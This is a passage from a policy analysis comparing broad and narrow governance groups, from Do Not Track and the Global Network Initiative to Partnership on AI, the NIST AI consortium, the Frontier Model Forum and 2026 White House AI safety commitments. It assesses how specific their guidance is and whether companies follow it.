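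That text contains the word "encouraged" nine times and never "shall" or "must". Judged by the four questions for specificity, its provision on sharing is reasonably clear about who is covered, namely companies that use the technology to identify people. It encourages them to give a person "the opportunity to control" the sharing of their facial data, but doesn't define control. It applies only when the recipient is an unaffiliated outsider that doesn't already have the data. It includes no request for evidence. The drafters wrote that detailed practices were "not feasible or practical" across so many uses, and they excluded security uses such as catching shoplifters.

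The advocates thought the result proved them right to leave. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016), they pointed out that the text did not even encourage companies to ask for consent. Trade associations welcomed the text, and one said it would advance privacy and accountability, according to Biometric Update's *NTIA finalizes commercial facial recognition code of conduct*. Other voluntary texts went further. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) compared eight of them and found that nearly all discussed both notice and consent, but that companies did not have to follow any of them.

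This case complicates the argument against broad membership. The narrower group that remained after the critics left wrote the vague text, and the critics had been asking for something more definite. But the full group had also produced nothing definite in 16 months. The consensus requirement let the critics withhold their approval, and once they did, the industry participants declared a consensus among themselves.

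### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative concerns government demands that internet and telecommunications companies hand over users' data or remove users' posts. Companies, human-rights groups, investors and academics spent two years negotiating its founding principles. *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung, 2025) reports that it had 22 members when it began in 2008 and more than 100 by 2025.

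Under the Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter*, the board has up to six company directors, three from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), two academics, one investor and an independent chair. Major decisions need two-thirds of the full board and at least half of each constituency. With every seat filled and nobody recused, that means nine of 13 votes, including at least three companies, two NGOs, one academic and the investor. Companies therefore cannot rewrite the principles alone, but four company directors can prevent the board from placing another company under special review, the status for members that fall short. The investor alone could block either decision.

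The Global Network Initiative requires its members to undergo assurance, which Do Not Track and the facial recognition text both lacked. Every two or three years, a company selects and pays an assessor accredited by the initiative. The assessor examines the company's policies and a sample of real cases, according to the initiative's *Foster Accountability*. The assessor's report is confidential. The board then decides whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to implement the principles, with improvement over time.

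Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* recorded that all three companies in the first round passed, and Global Network Initiative (2016) reported that all five in the second round did too. The members may have been careful, but the test is also easy to pass, because "good faith" has no threshold and a company that starts from a low level can still improve. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the reports. Confidentiality is useful, though, because companies would be unlikely to show assessors sensitive government demands if the details became public.

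Two members left the Global Network Initiative over doubts about how it assessed companies. EFF resigned in 2013, after leaks about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, because the government had forbidden the companies to disclose what they were doing, so even an independent audit could miss secret weaknesses in their security. It did not accuse the companies of bad faith. Labowitz and Posner (2016), in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, wrote that the initiative lacked staff, a shared vision and a credible, transparent way to evaluate companies. They thought it premature to settle terms for admitting a group of telecommunications companies before fixing these problems. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave the same advice about treaties, which was to deepen cooperation before widening membership. The initiative went ahead, and by its 2021–22 round it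 was assessing Vodafone, Orange and Telenor, among others, according to its *Assessment FAQ*.

The initiative has lasted much longer than the Do Not Track group, although its members are at least as varied. This is probably because companies and human-rights groups often want the same thing when a government demands data. For example, they worked together against a surveillance bill in Britain. Advertisers and privacy advocates in the Do Not Track group had no common opponent. A consortium can therefore have members from every sector without much conflict between their interests, at least on some subjects. MSI Integrity's doubts about the measured impact of multi-stakeholder groups apply here too.

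### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017. They had already agreed to share a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images and videos. When one company finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to the database. Other members compare new uploads with the database, and each decides under its own rules whether to remove a match. Four companies with similar problems could agree on this quickly. They also had little need to police one another, because every member benefits from the others' entries.

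The database worked on a technical level. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, members added fingerprints of more than 800 visually distinct versions of the footage to the database. These additions show that members used the system, but not how many people avoided seeing the video or whether fewer copies led to less violence.

Critics focused on oversight of the companies. Human-rights groups objected that independent researchers could not inspect the entries for mistakes. A video that documents a war crime can look much like propaganda, and one company's error could lead several others to delete the same evidence. The forum later became a separate organisation with an advisory committee of governments, academics and civil-society groups, but member companies kept control of the governing board.

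This case is good evidence for the argument that narrow groups lack credibility, although the companies still built and used the system without outsiders. The absence of outsiders mattered when errors affected people outside the membership, whose complaints the founders had less reason to anticipate.

### The limits of case histories

A collection of well-known cases will make consensus look worse than it is, because people who abandon a process tend to explain why in public. Mayer, Swire, the advertising alliance and EFF all left written accounts, but a group that agrees on a sensible document may leave only the document. For example, NTIA's earlier talks on privacy notices in mobile apps produced a code in 2013, which has attracted much less attention than the walkout over facial recognition.

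The witnesses are also few and biased. Tene and Hughes relied on six interviews, two of them with officials who had run other processes, and quoted Mayer, who had resigned in frustration, far more than anyone else. His account of the changing rules is plausible, partly because the advertising alliance, which agreed with him about little else, quoted it in its withdrawal letter.

Even with perfect records, each result would have too many possible explanations. Do Not Track had many participants, opposed interests, unclear rules, weak chairs, an unexpected move by Microsoft and no law behind it. Any of these might have been enough to make it fail, and nobody can rerun the talks with one of them removed. Simcoe could separate some causes of delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force because he studied hundreds of working groups under the same rules. Internet policy has only a handful of cases,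 and the rules differ in each.

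## The record of broad AI coalitions: Partnership on AI and the NIST consortium

The talks on Do Not Track and facial recognition broke down in public, but Partnership on AI has kept some of the same companies and campaigners in one organisation for ten years. Its record therefore shows what a broad coalition produces when it lasts.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded Partnership on AI in 2016, according to the organisation's *Progress Through Partnership*, and Apple joined the following year. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, and VentureBeat reported that over half were non-profit, civic or human-rights groups. Five years later, it counted more than 140 organisations in 17 countries.

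Philanthropic donors supply 47% of the Partnership on AI's revenue, and companies supply the rest. Leibowicz explained in *Regulating Reality* (2025) that corporate members make a yearly contribution, while public-interest groups pay no dues. The board approves every new member but not individual texts. Staff draft each text with a working group and publish it in the organisation's name, with a note that it doesn't represent the views of the people or organisations that contributed. Members can't veto a text and don't commit to following it.

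### The guidance on deploying foundation models

In 2023 Partnership on AI published *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models that other companies build products on. A steering committee formed in December 2022 guided the work. The organisation's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* lists people from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta and the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network, along with several research institutes. Drafting formally began with a workshop in April 2023, and the organisation planned to release a version for public comment that October. This six-month schedule was short compared with the two years it took to produce its guidance on consulting the public.

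More than 40 institutions contributed, but the working group was much smaller. Partnership on AI names 15 people:

- eight from companies (Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI)
- five from research and policy institutes
- two from its own staff.

Nobody on the list came from a trade union or a consumer group. The companies that the guidance addresses made up the largest bloc of its drafters. Most of the leading American developers took part, but the working group was much less varied than the full membership.

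To use the guidance, a developer goes to a website and selects the type of model (narrow, general-purpose or frontier) and how the model will be released, for example openly or through a service that the developer controls. The site then displays up to 22 guidelines. Most have "baseline" practices, the suggested minimum, and "recommended" practices that go further. The guidance is tiered by model type, but the tiers have no numerical boundaries. One sign of a frontier model, for instance, is that its computing resources "greatly exceed current standards".

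The table applies the four questions about specificity to six baseline practices for frontier models released through a controlled service. This is the only category to which all 22 guidelines apply. The six practices come from different stages of a model's life and are not a random sample.

| Baseline practice | Who must act? | What must they do? | When, or at what threshold? | What evidence would show it? |
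|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a "pre-systems card" describing planned tests and safety work | Developer | Clear, with contents listed | Before research begins | The card, though only regulators need to receive it, and only where required |
| Let outside researchers evaluate the model | Developer | Give "sufficient" access, computing power and time | Before deployment | The developer's own account of the results |
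| Pay the people who label training data above the local living wage | Developer or its contractor | Clear | Clear, though estimates of a living wage vary | None |
| Report critical incidents | Developer | Notify "appropriate" regulators and partners | No deadline and no definition of "critical" | None beyond the notice |
| Report environmental impacts | Developer | Measure energy, carbon "and other metrics" | None | The report |
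| Disclose severe risks to the labour market | Developer | Assess the risks and share the findings | The developer sets its own threshold | The shared findings |

The guidance always specifies who must act, unlike the vague sentence about "organisations" in the earlier example. It is weakest on thresholds and evidence, and none of the six practices fully answers all four questions.

Disagreement among members may be one reason for this, but the published account of the drafting names the participants without recording who wanted which words. Another possible reason is lack of knowledge, since the guidance calls outside auditing of models "an open challenge" and notes that practices for reporting incidents are still emerging. Partnership on AI also never meant the text as a full set of instructions, and hoped that other groups would write more specific guidance to go with it. The guidance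 leaves some of the technical detail to a narrower coalition, pointing to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for the tests themselves.

The provision on wages suggests that breadth was not the main obstacle. It is among the most precise of the six and would cost developers money, yet a working group that included eight company employees accepted it. Partnership on AI had published guidance on hiring data workers two years earlier, so the drafters probably had something specific to build on.

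#### Whether developers follow it

Evidence of adoption is thin. The guidance's web page quotes praise from senior people at Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Intel, most of whom were on Partnership on AI's board at the time, but none of them promises in these quotations to follow the guidance.

The evidence on whether developers follow Partnership on AI's recommendations is better, because its staff have twice reviewed what developers publish. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, the 2025 review by Pratt and Tanjaya, covered four practices for models already in use: sharing data on how people use them, supporting research on their social effects, reporting incidents and violations of the rules for users, and sharing users' feedback. It found that developers collected some of this information but generally did not share it.

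The first obstacle was the lack of agreed standards and templates, which let organisations say that others should do the reporting. The 2023 guidance had not supplied them. Its baseline practice on transparency reports was to "participate in collaborative initiatives" to develop a reporting standard, which a company could do for years without reporting anything.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 developers and draws on more than 150 documents. The leading developers had made significant progress in sharing usage data and moderate progress on the other three practices, while the rest had made limited progress in reporting incidents. Developers still measured environmental impacts in different ways, which is unsurprising because the guideline specifies no method. They had published no research on the risk of abuse among data workers,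 so outsiders have little basis for judging whether they follow the provision on wages.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), an independent study, reached similar conclusions. It examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models and 183 evaluations published afterwards, and found uneven coverage of environmental impact and labour practices.

Some developers do some of what the guidance recommends, but nobody has shown that they do it because of the guidance. Pratt and Tanjaya cited Anthropic as an early example of sharing usage data, and an Anthropic employee was in the working group. The guidance may have prompted the sharing, or companies already inclined to share data may be more likely to join. The 2026 review says that the public doesn't know how common serious incidents are, so there is no baseline for measuring whether harm has fallen.

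### Case reports on synthetic media

Partnership on AI asked more of the organisations that backed its framework on synthetic media, meaning images, video and sound that AI has generated or significantly altered. After signing up, they wrote reports on how they had handled a real case. Ten organisations backed the framework at its launch in February 2023, including Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI, TikTok and the human-rights group WITNESS. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later, according to Meedan, a non-profit that also signed.

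The framework gives separate advice to those who build the tools, create the content and distribute it. The deployment guidance, which refers developers to the framework for details, recommends both a visible notice and a signal embedded in the file for content that an average person could not identify as synthetic. Together they are fairly clear about who should do what. Deciding whether content meets the threshold takes judgement, and the case reports supply some of the evidence for it.

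Eighteen supporters of Partnership on AI's framework had submitted reports by 2025. Two of the reports listed in its *From Principles to Practices* (2024) concern how to hide the identity of a news source who appears on camera. The BBC decided to use AI for this, and CBC News in Canada decided not to. Their circumstances may have differed, but the framework evidently left the decision to the broadcasters.

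Other reports describe products. Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media* explains how the two companies show users where an image came from. According to Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, a notice that says only whether AI made or edited something can make it harder for people to judge whether to trust the content, a problem that an audit that only checked for labels would have missed.

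The reports show that some supporters followed parts of the framework, but each organisation described its own conduct. Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) calls the reports a "limited sample". The reports can't show that the framework changed anyone's conduct, because supporters had other reasons to act. Many of the largest AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop signals for AI-generated images, and the EU's AI Act includes labelling requirements.

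Some participants doubted that voluntary guidance changes much. Leibowicz, who led the synthetic media work at Partnership on AI, interviewed 13 people from participating organisations and ten policymakers while a doctoral student. One industry participant said voluntary commitments are "not effective at motivating action of any kind, let alone collective action". Others valued them as a first step towards regulation. The criticism carries some weight because Leibowicz openly supports multi-stakeholder work and knew many of the interviewees, which would, if anything, have made them more polite.

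The same industry participant was surprised by how hard it was to get even minimal agreement among companies. A media participant said that platforms and broadcasters closely guard their screen space, which makes a common label difficult. These are conflicts between companies over who gains and who loses, and they would remain if all the charities left.

### Access Now's resignation

The digital-rights organisation Access Now resigned from Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year as a member. It had joined hoping to influence companies, but wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had less and less of a role to play. It had not found that membership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also blamed "the lack of consensus and radically differing views between stakeholders" for outputs that did not help with its priorities.

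Those priorities were human-rights impact assessments and firm limits on some uses of AI, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. Endorsing a ban would almost certainly have caused conflict among Partnership on AI's members, who included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold the technology, and the ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF, which had led or supported campaigns to ban it. The partnership published an educational resource on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

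This is the clearest sign in the organisation's record that its members' varied interests weakened a text. It explained the technology but made no recommendation on a question that sharply divided them. Terah Lyons, then the organisation's executive director, gave VentureBeat a different reason, saying it decides case by case where taking a position would do the most good. A narrower group might have done no better, since vendors alone were unlikely to recommend a ban and campaigners alone could have written one that no vendor had agreed to.

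In June 2020, during mass protests and four months before the letter, Amazon and Microsoft had temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to American police. Facial recognition was the issue Access Now cared about, and the companies acted without any guidance from Partnership on AI to do so.

Access Now's claim that companies had not changed rests on one member's experience over one year. Lyons answered that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation's programmes were only two years old. Lyons gave the example of Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes, and also mentioned work on fairness but would not name the companies involved. Entering a contest doesn't show that a company builds or sells its products differently, so this reply did little to answer the complaint.

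### The case for the Partnership

Better examples came later. Partnership on AI reports that in 2022 Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on hiring data workers, and Meta cited its advice on publishing AI research when it released a language model. It also reports that three organisations, including the UN's humanitarian office, tried out its method for documenting AI systems. DeepMind's decision is probably the strongest evidence of adoption on the list. Meta's citation is weaker evidence, because a company can cite advice that describes what it had already decided to do. The list comes from a page celebrating Partnership on AI's tenth anniversary, so the organisation had every reason to include its best examples.

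According to the same page, conversations among members at a 2019 meeting inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which writes a specification for recording how someone made or edited an image. Leibowicz traces the coalition to an initiative that Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and the New York Times led in 2020. If both accounts are right, one of the Partnership's larger effects came through a specification that another group wrote. Members with different interests met at the Partnership, and a few who agreed on a problem worked on it elsewhere.

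Its governance has also changed since Access Now left. In 2025 it set up a European steering committee, its first outside North America, and added 13 partners. In July 2026 the Partnership, which by then had more than 150 partners, announced a "Progress Hub", where organisations will record their work on responsible AI, and a yearly report assessing the results (Partnership on AI, 2026). People from outside the membership will help to guide the report. Rebecca Finlay, the chief executive, said that the field doesn't lack principles and that "what it lacks is proof", a remark that fits the Partnership's own record. The Hub will not be public until spring 2027, and entries that organisations write about themselves will have the same weakness as the case reports unless somebody checks them.

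These changes give the Partnership more members abroad and perhaps better evidence, but it is unclear whether they give civil society more power over the texts, which was closer to Access Now's complaint. Non-profits had equal numbers on the board from the start.

Members belong mostly for access to other people. Organisations that joined in 2025 told Partnership on AI that they wanted to learn from peers and contribute expertise, and SeedAI, an American policy group, worried that too few people make decisions about AI. A civil-society participant told Leibowicz that the Partnership had a financial interest in keeping Facebook happy, but that there was "just enough distance". Esha Bhandari of the ACLU called the deployment guidance "a critical contribution to public discussion" but insisted that new regulation was urgent. A group with any of these views could sensibly stay, even if Access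 Now was right that companies hadn't changed.

The ACLU is still on Partnership on AI's 2025 list of partners, but Amnesty International, EFF and Human Rights Watch, all members in 2020, are not. The list doesn't include dates or reasons for their leaving. The organisation now has more members but fewer of the large campaigning groups most likely to object to a weak text.

### The NIST consortium

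NIST invited organisations to join its consortium in November 2023. More than 600 applied within 75 days, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. The consortium started in February 2024 with more than 200 members and grew to over 280, including AI developers, universities, civil-society groups, and state and local governments. It was larger than Partnership on AI and covered as many sectors.

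Only organisations can join the NIST consortium. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. Members must name everyone who will take part and are expected to contribute expertise, products, data or models. NIST listed nine areas of work, including tests for dangerous capabilities and tools for authenticating digital content, and set up five working groups. The members first met in person in December 2024, ten months after the launch.

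NIST's page on the original consortium, last updated in March 2025, describes what members would develop but names no finished guideline. NIST's best-known guidance on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, predates the consortium. Members may have influenced other NIST documents, which the agency publishes under its own name. But without a finished text that is clearly the consortium's, nobody can assess how specific its guidance is or whether companies follow it.

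The terms suggest that members advised while NIST made the decisions. NIST told applicants that it could not guarantee it would use their submissions. Members may have a larger role in the "zero drafts" on testing AI systems that one group is now due to prepare. These are early but thorough versions of standards that then go to private-sector standards bodies, so members could write much of the initial text, but others would settle the final wording.

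#### A new name and a restart

The consortium had been housed in the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium will focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and on promoting the use of American AI. NIST cited a 2025 executive order and the administration's AI Action Plan. It invited new applicants and required existing members to sign an amended agreement.

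Two months later, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said that activities should "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which implies that much of the work had stopped. Six groups were preparing to start work on subjects such as evaluation methods, templates for documenting AI systems, and chemical and biological security. NIST was restarting the chemical and biological security group from the original consortium. Quarrels among members may have slowed the early work, but the consortium's new purpose followed a change in government policy, and having 280 members did not protect it from that change.

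The amended agreement also limits what members can say. They may publish one approved statement about the consortium and repost NIST's announcements, but they must not go beyond that wording, and they must submit opinion articles to NIST for clearance. A current member could not easily publish a letter like Access Now's. By Lerner and Tirole's reasoning, the public has less reason to trust guidance from a consortium whose civil-society members cannot block a text or freely say they disagree with it.

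### The UK's assurance consortium

The British government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 to help build a profession of people who check AI systems. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists eight founding members. Six are organisations: BCS, the chartered institute for IT, which leads the group; four bodies concerned with standards, accreditation, measurement and quality; and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research charity. The other two are independent experts. No AI developer is a founding member, and companies have a separate advisory group led by the trade association techUK. This is nearly the reverse of the Partnership's working group, in which developers were the largest bloc.

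It has an initial term of one year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what it should deliver in that time, including a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework, and requirements for the information assessors need. So far it has published plans but no guidance. The work on information could be the most useful for AI safety, because Partnership on AI recommended "sufficient" access for outside evaluators without saying how much, and professional testers are well placed to specify the amount.

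## The record of small groups of AI developers

Only AI developers can join the Frontier Model Forum, unlike the UK's assurance consortium, which began with no developers among its members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. If a small, uniform membership is enough to produce precise guidance that changes conduct, the Forum is one of the first places where this should be visible.

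### The Frontier Model Forum

The founders' joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, set three conditions for membership. A member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a "strong commitment" to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. Universities and campaign groups therefore can't join. The announcement defined frontier models as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes any company whose best model only matches the leaders', even if that model is just as dangerous. The founders can't have meant it that strictly, because it could have excluded some of them too.

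The commitment condition would do badly on the four-question test because it mentions "technical and institutional approaches" but no particular action, threshold or evidence. The existing members therefore have to judge whether an applicant is committed enough.

The Frontier Model Forum's founders gave it three tasks: identifying good safety practices, supporting research (including a public library of tests), and setting up secure ways to share information about risks. In its early description of these plans, the Forum said an executive board would lead the work, and promised to set up an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds and to consult governments and civil society. Advisers can improve a text but can't withhold approval, so by Lerner and Tirole's reasoning they add little credibility unless they are free to criticise the result in public.

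The order of events suggests that the companies initially influenced the Forum, rather than the reverse. Anthropic published its policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The Forum only began publishing technical reports on such policies in 2025. By then these members had settled on the basic design of testing a model for particular dangerous abilities and adding safeguards if it crosses a threshold.

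Guidance that collects what leading developers already do can still help a company that is behind them. But a match between a leading member's policy and the guidance is not evidence that the guidance changed anything.

Small groups are better suited to sharing information. A company that discovers a way around a model's safeguards will more readily tell five rivals than 280 organisations, and each member gains from what the others report, as with the shared database of terrorist videos. But the Forum's members signed an agreement to share such information only in early 2025, more than a year and a half after the Forum was founded. Their exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies tell each other.

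### A standards authority without a regulator

Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, now want a stronger body. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body on 14 July 2026. He wanted it to be modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, instead of being a new federal agency. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They have tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It had apparently not launched by early December.

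FINRA's power comes from federal law. A firm that trades securities for the public must generally belong to it, so FINRA's rules cover most such firms, and expulsion can end a firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, can overturn FINRA's penalties and approves most of its rules, which limits the brokers' freedom to write rules that suit themselves.

The planned authority would have neither government oversight nor compulsory membership. Austin (2026) argued in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the AI companies are unlikely to get an equivalent. The lack of compulsory membership may matter just as much. A developer that the authority expelled could keep selling its models unless large customers refused to buy from it. In this respect the plan is closer to Responsible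 Care, the chemical industry's programme, than to the nuclear operators' institute, which could take its findings to a regulator with the power to close a plant.

#### What it would do

李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gave a fuller account, in Chinese, of The Information's report. The authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also set qualifications for auditors and work out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises.

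Partnership on AI's deployment guidance was vague about both outside testing and incident reports. Once the authority publishes something on these subjects, readers will be able to compare a broad group with a narrow one that includes several of the same companies. So far they can compare only plans, which are always more precise than the compromises a group's members reach.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing. Some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add their own, but nobody had settled how to divide the work. Stan noted that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers either.

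The people under discussion for the leadership came from both political parties. They included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who also advises the Commerce Department's centre. The working group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

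An independent leader could play the part of Farrell and Simcoe's neutral participant, if the companies gave that person the final word.

#### Why federal oversight fell away

The companies had first wanted a body that the government would help run. In June 2026, after months of infighting among officials, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to new models. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the order was voluntary and weaker than an earlier draft, which had a much longer review period.

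The White House also drafted an order for a public-private standards body, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

This real case resembles the five-firm example. Companies that disliked new rules helped stop an arrangement that might have covered everyone, and those that wanted rules went ahead alone. The strategy of starting small and admitting others later now depends on whether the reluctant companies will have a reason to join.

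### Six companies and a set of deadlines

Meta and Nvidia did sign a different text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026, together with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord has four layers: controls on the models, monitoring by the company's own staff, independent audits, and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* called it voluntary but "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

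The Accord set no dates. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force adopted its charter in October. The task force met the six companies on 3 December to agree on dates. The table applies the four questions to the resulting commitments, using the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) and the quotations in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

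| Commitment | Who must act? | What must they do? | When? | What evidence would show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Each company | Form a team to "monitor model safety", of no stated size or authority | By 31 December 2026 | None stated |
| External auditor | Each company | Hire one, with no stated qualifications or scope beyond monitoring safety | By 31 December 2026 | None stated |
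| Plan for technical controls | Each company | Announce a roadmap and timeline | By 31 December 2026 | The announcement |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | Each company | Have them in place, at no stated level | By 31 January 2027 | None stated |
| Review by the board | Each company | "Aim to" have an independent committee meet and review compliance | By 31 January 2027 | None stated |

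The commitments specify who must act and when, which most of the Partnership's practices do not, but they are much less precise about what the companies must do. For example, a company could meet the first deadline by giving three existing employees a new job title. One aim of the controls is that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", but each company can decide for itself what counts as unexpected.

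The commitments demand more of some companies than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had safety teams for years, so the first item requires little of them. Hiring an outside auditor is probably a bigger step, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline, and hiring them will change very little if they never report.

#### Who checks

The companies choose the people who do most of the checking. They hire the auditors, and a committee of their own board conducts the review. The Global Network Initiative also lets a company select and pay its assessor, but the initiative must accredit the assessor, and a board that includes non-company members votes on the result. The Accord's deadlines include no similar requirements. The Standards Authority is tasked with writing qualifications for auditors, but the companies are due to hire their auditors before it is likely to have written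 any.

The government's role after the deadlines is unclear. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called the deadlines binding but said nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Semafor, which broke the story, called the Accord itself "nonbinding", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). "Nonbinding" fits the known facts better, since no one has described a penalty.

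The same six companies agreed to a text without dates in September and to dates in December. Their interests had not changed, but a task force with a charter had called them back to discuss implementation. This is one case over two months, and dates are the easiest part of a commitment to add. Still, it suggests that a group can make its first text more specific without losing members, if someone keeps asking it to.

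### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the six companies agreed to those deadlines, a much broader group that included people from four of them released a far vaguer text. King Charles had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran confidential discussions afterwards. The foundation published the resulting ten principles on 4 December. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

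The principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for humans to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). Developers are to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design". Of the four questions, that phrase addresses only who must act. According to Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026), the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. LaCasse, however, calls the companies signatories, so it is unclear who has adopted the text.

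Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted dated commitments in a group of six companies but only general principles in a group drawn from every sector. This is some evidence against broad membership, but the two texts also had different purposes. Ditchley's stated aim was to help people ask the right questions, not to prescribe a regulatory system. The American officials who dealt with the six companies also had the power to regulate them, which a king does not. The drafters might have written something just as general even if the charities had not taken part.

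The king spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but the talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which sentences the disagreement softened. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said the next job was to put the principles into practice, starting with who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. The four questions test that job.

### Competition law

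Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to fix prices or limit what they sell, so developers who want to coordinate have a legal problem that charities and universities mostly don't. The legal risk is greatest for the most demanding guidance. A common form for reporting incidents is unlikely to cause trouble, but an agreement among the leading developers to hold back their next models for three months might, because it would deprive customers of products and spare the companies from competing to release them.

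Austin writes that the leading developers have called competition law the biggest obstacle to working together on safety. The Accord appears to help, since it gives the companies federal approval to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. Austin compares this to a "soft antitrust waiver", but also thinks the administration could use it as a threat, tolerating the coordination it likes and prosecuting the rest.

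There are grounds for that suspicion. According to Austin, Trump had warned developers that the government could use its "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against them if they slowed AI down. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, attended the signing of the Accord and the next morning disclosed an investigation into several of the companies. He then became a vice chair of the task force. The investigation concerns harm to consumers, not collusion, but the FTC also enforces competition law.

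Even with presidential approval, state governments and private companies could bring their own competition cases, and a later administration could take a different view. A rival shut out of the group would have the strongest reason to sue, so a small group has an incentive to publish its admission criteria and apply them evenly. Doing so would not by itself make an agreement to delay releases lawful.

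### Objections and replies

The most common objection to small groups is that companies that write their own rules will write ones they can easily meet. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and in December asked Congress to create a standalone regulator. Defenders reply that much of the expertise in testing advanced models is inside the companies. That is a good reason to have their staff help with drafting, but not to let them judge the results. Expertise also doesn't guarantee precise wording. The six companies behind the Accord include several of the most knowledgeable in the world, but their minimum standards don't specify a minimum level.

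Another worry is that a standard will keep rivals out, especially those that release open models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose the authority required developers to withdraw a model after a serious incident. A company that runs its model on its own servers could comply within hours, but an open-model developer couldn't recall copies already downloaded. The danger might justify the rule, but the rule could still greatly benefit the three companies that wrote it. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear this kind of barrier, and that open-model developers would struggle to take part in writing the standards.

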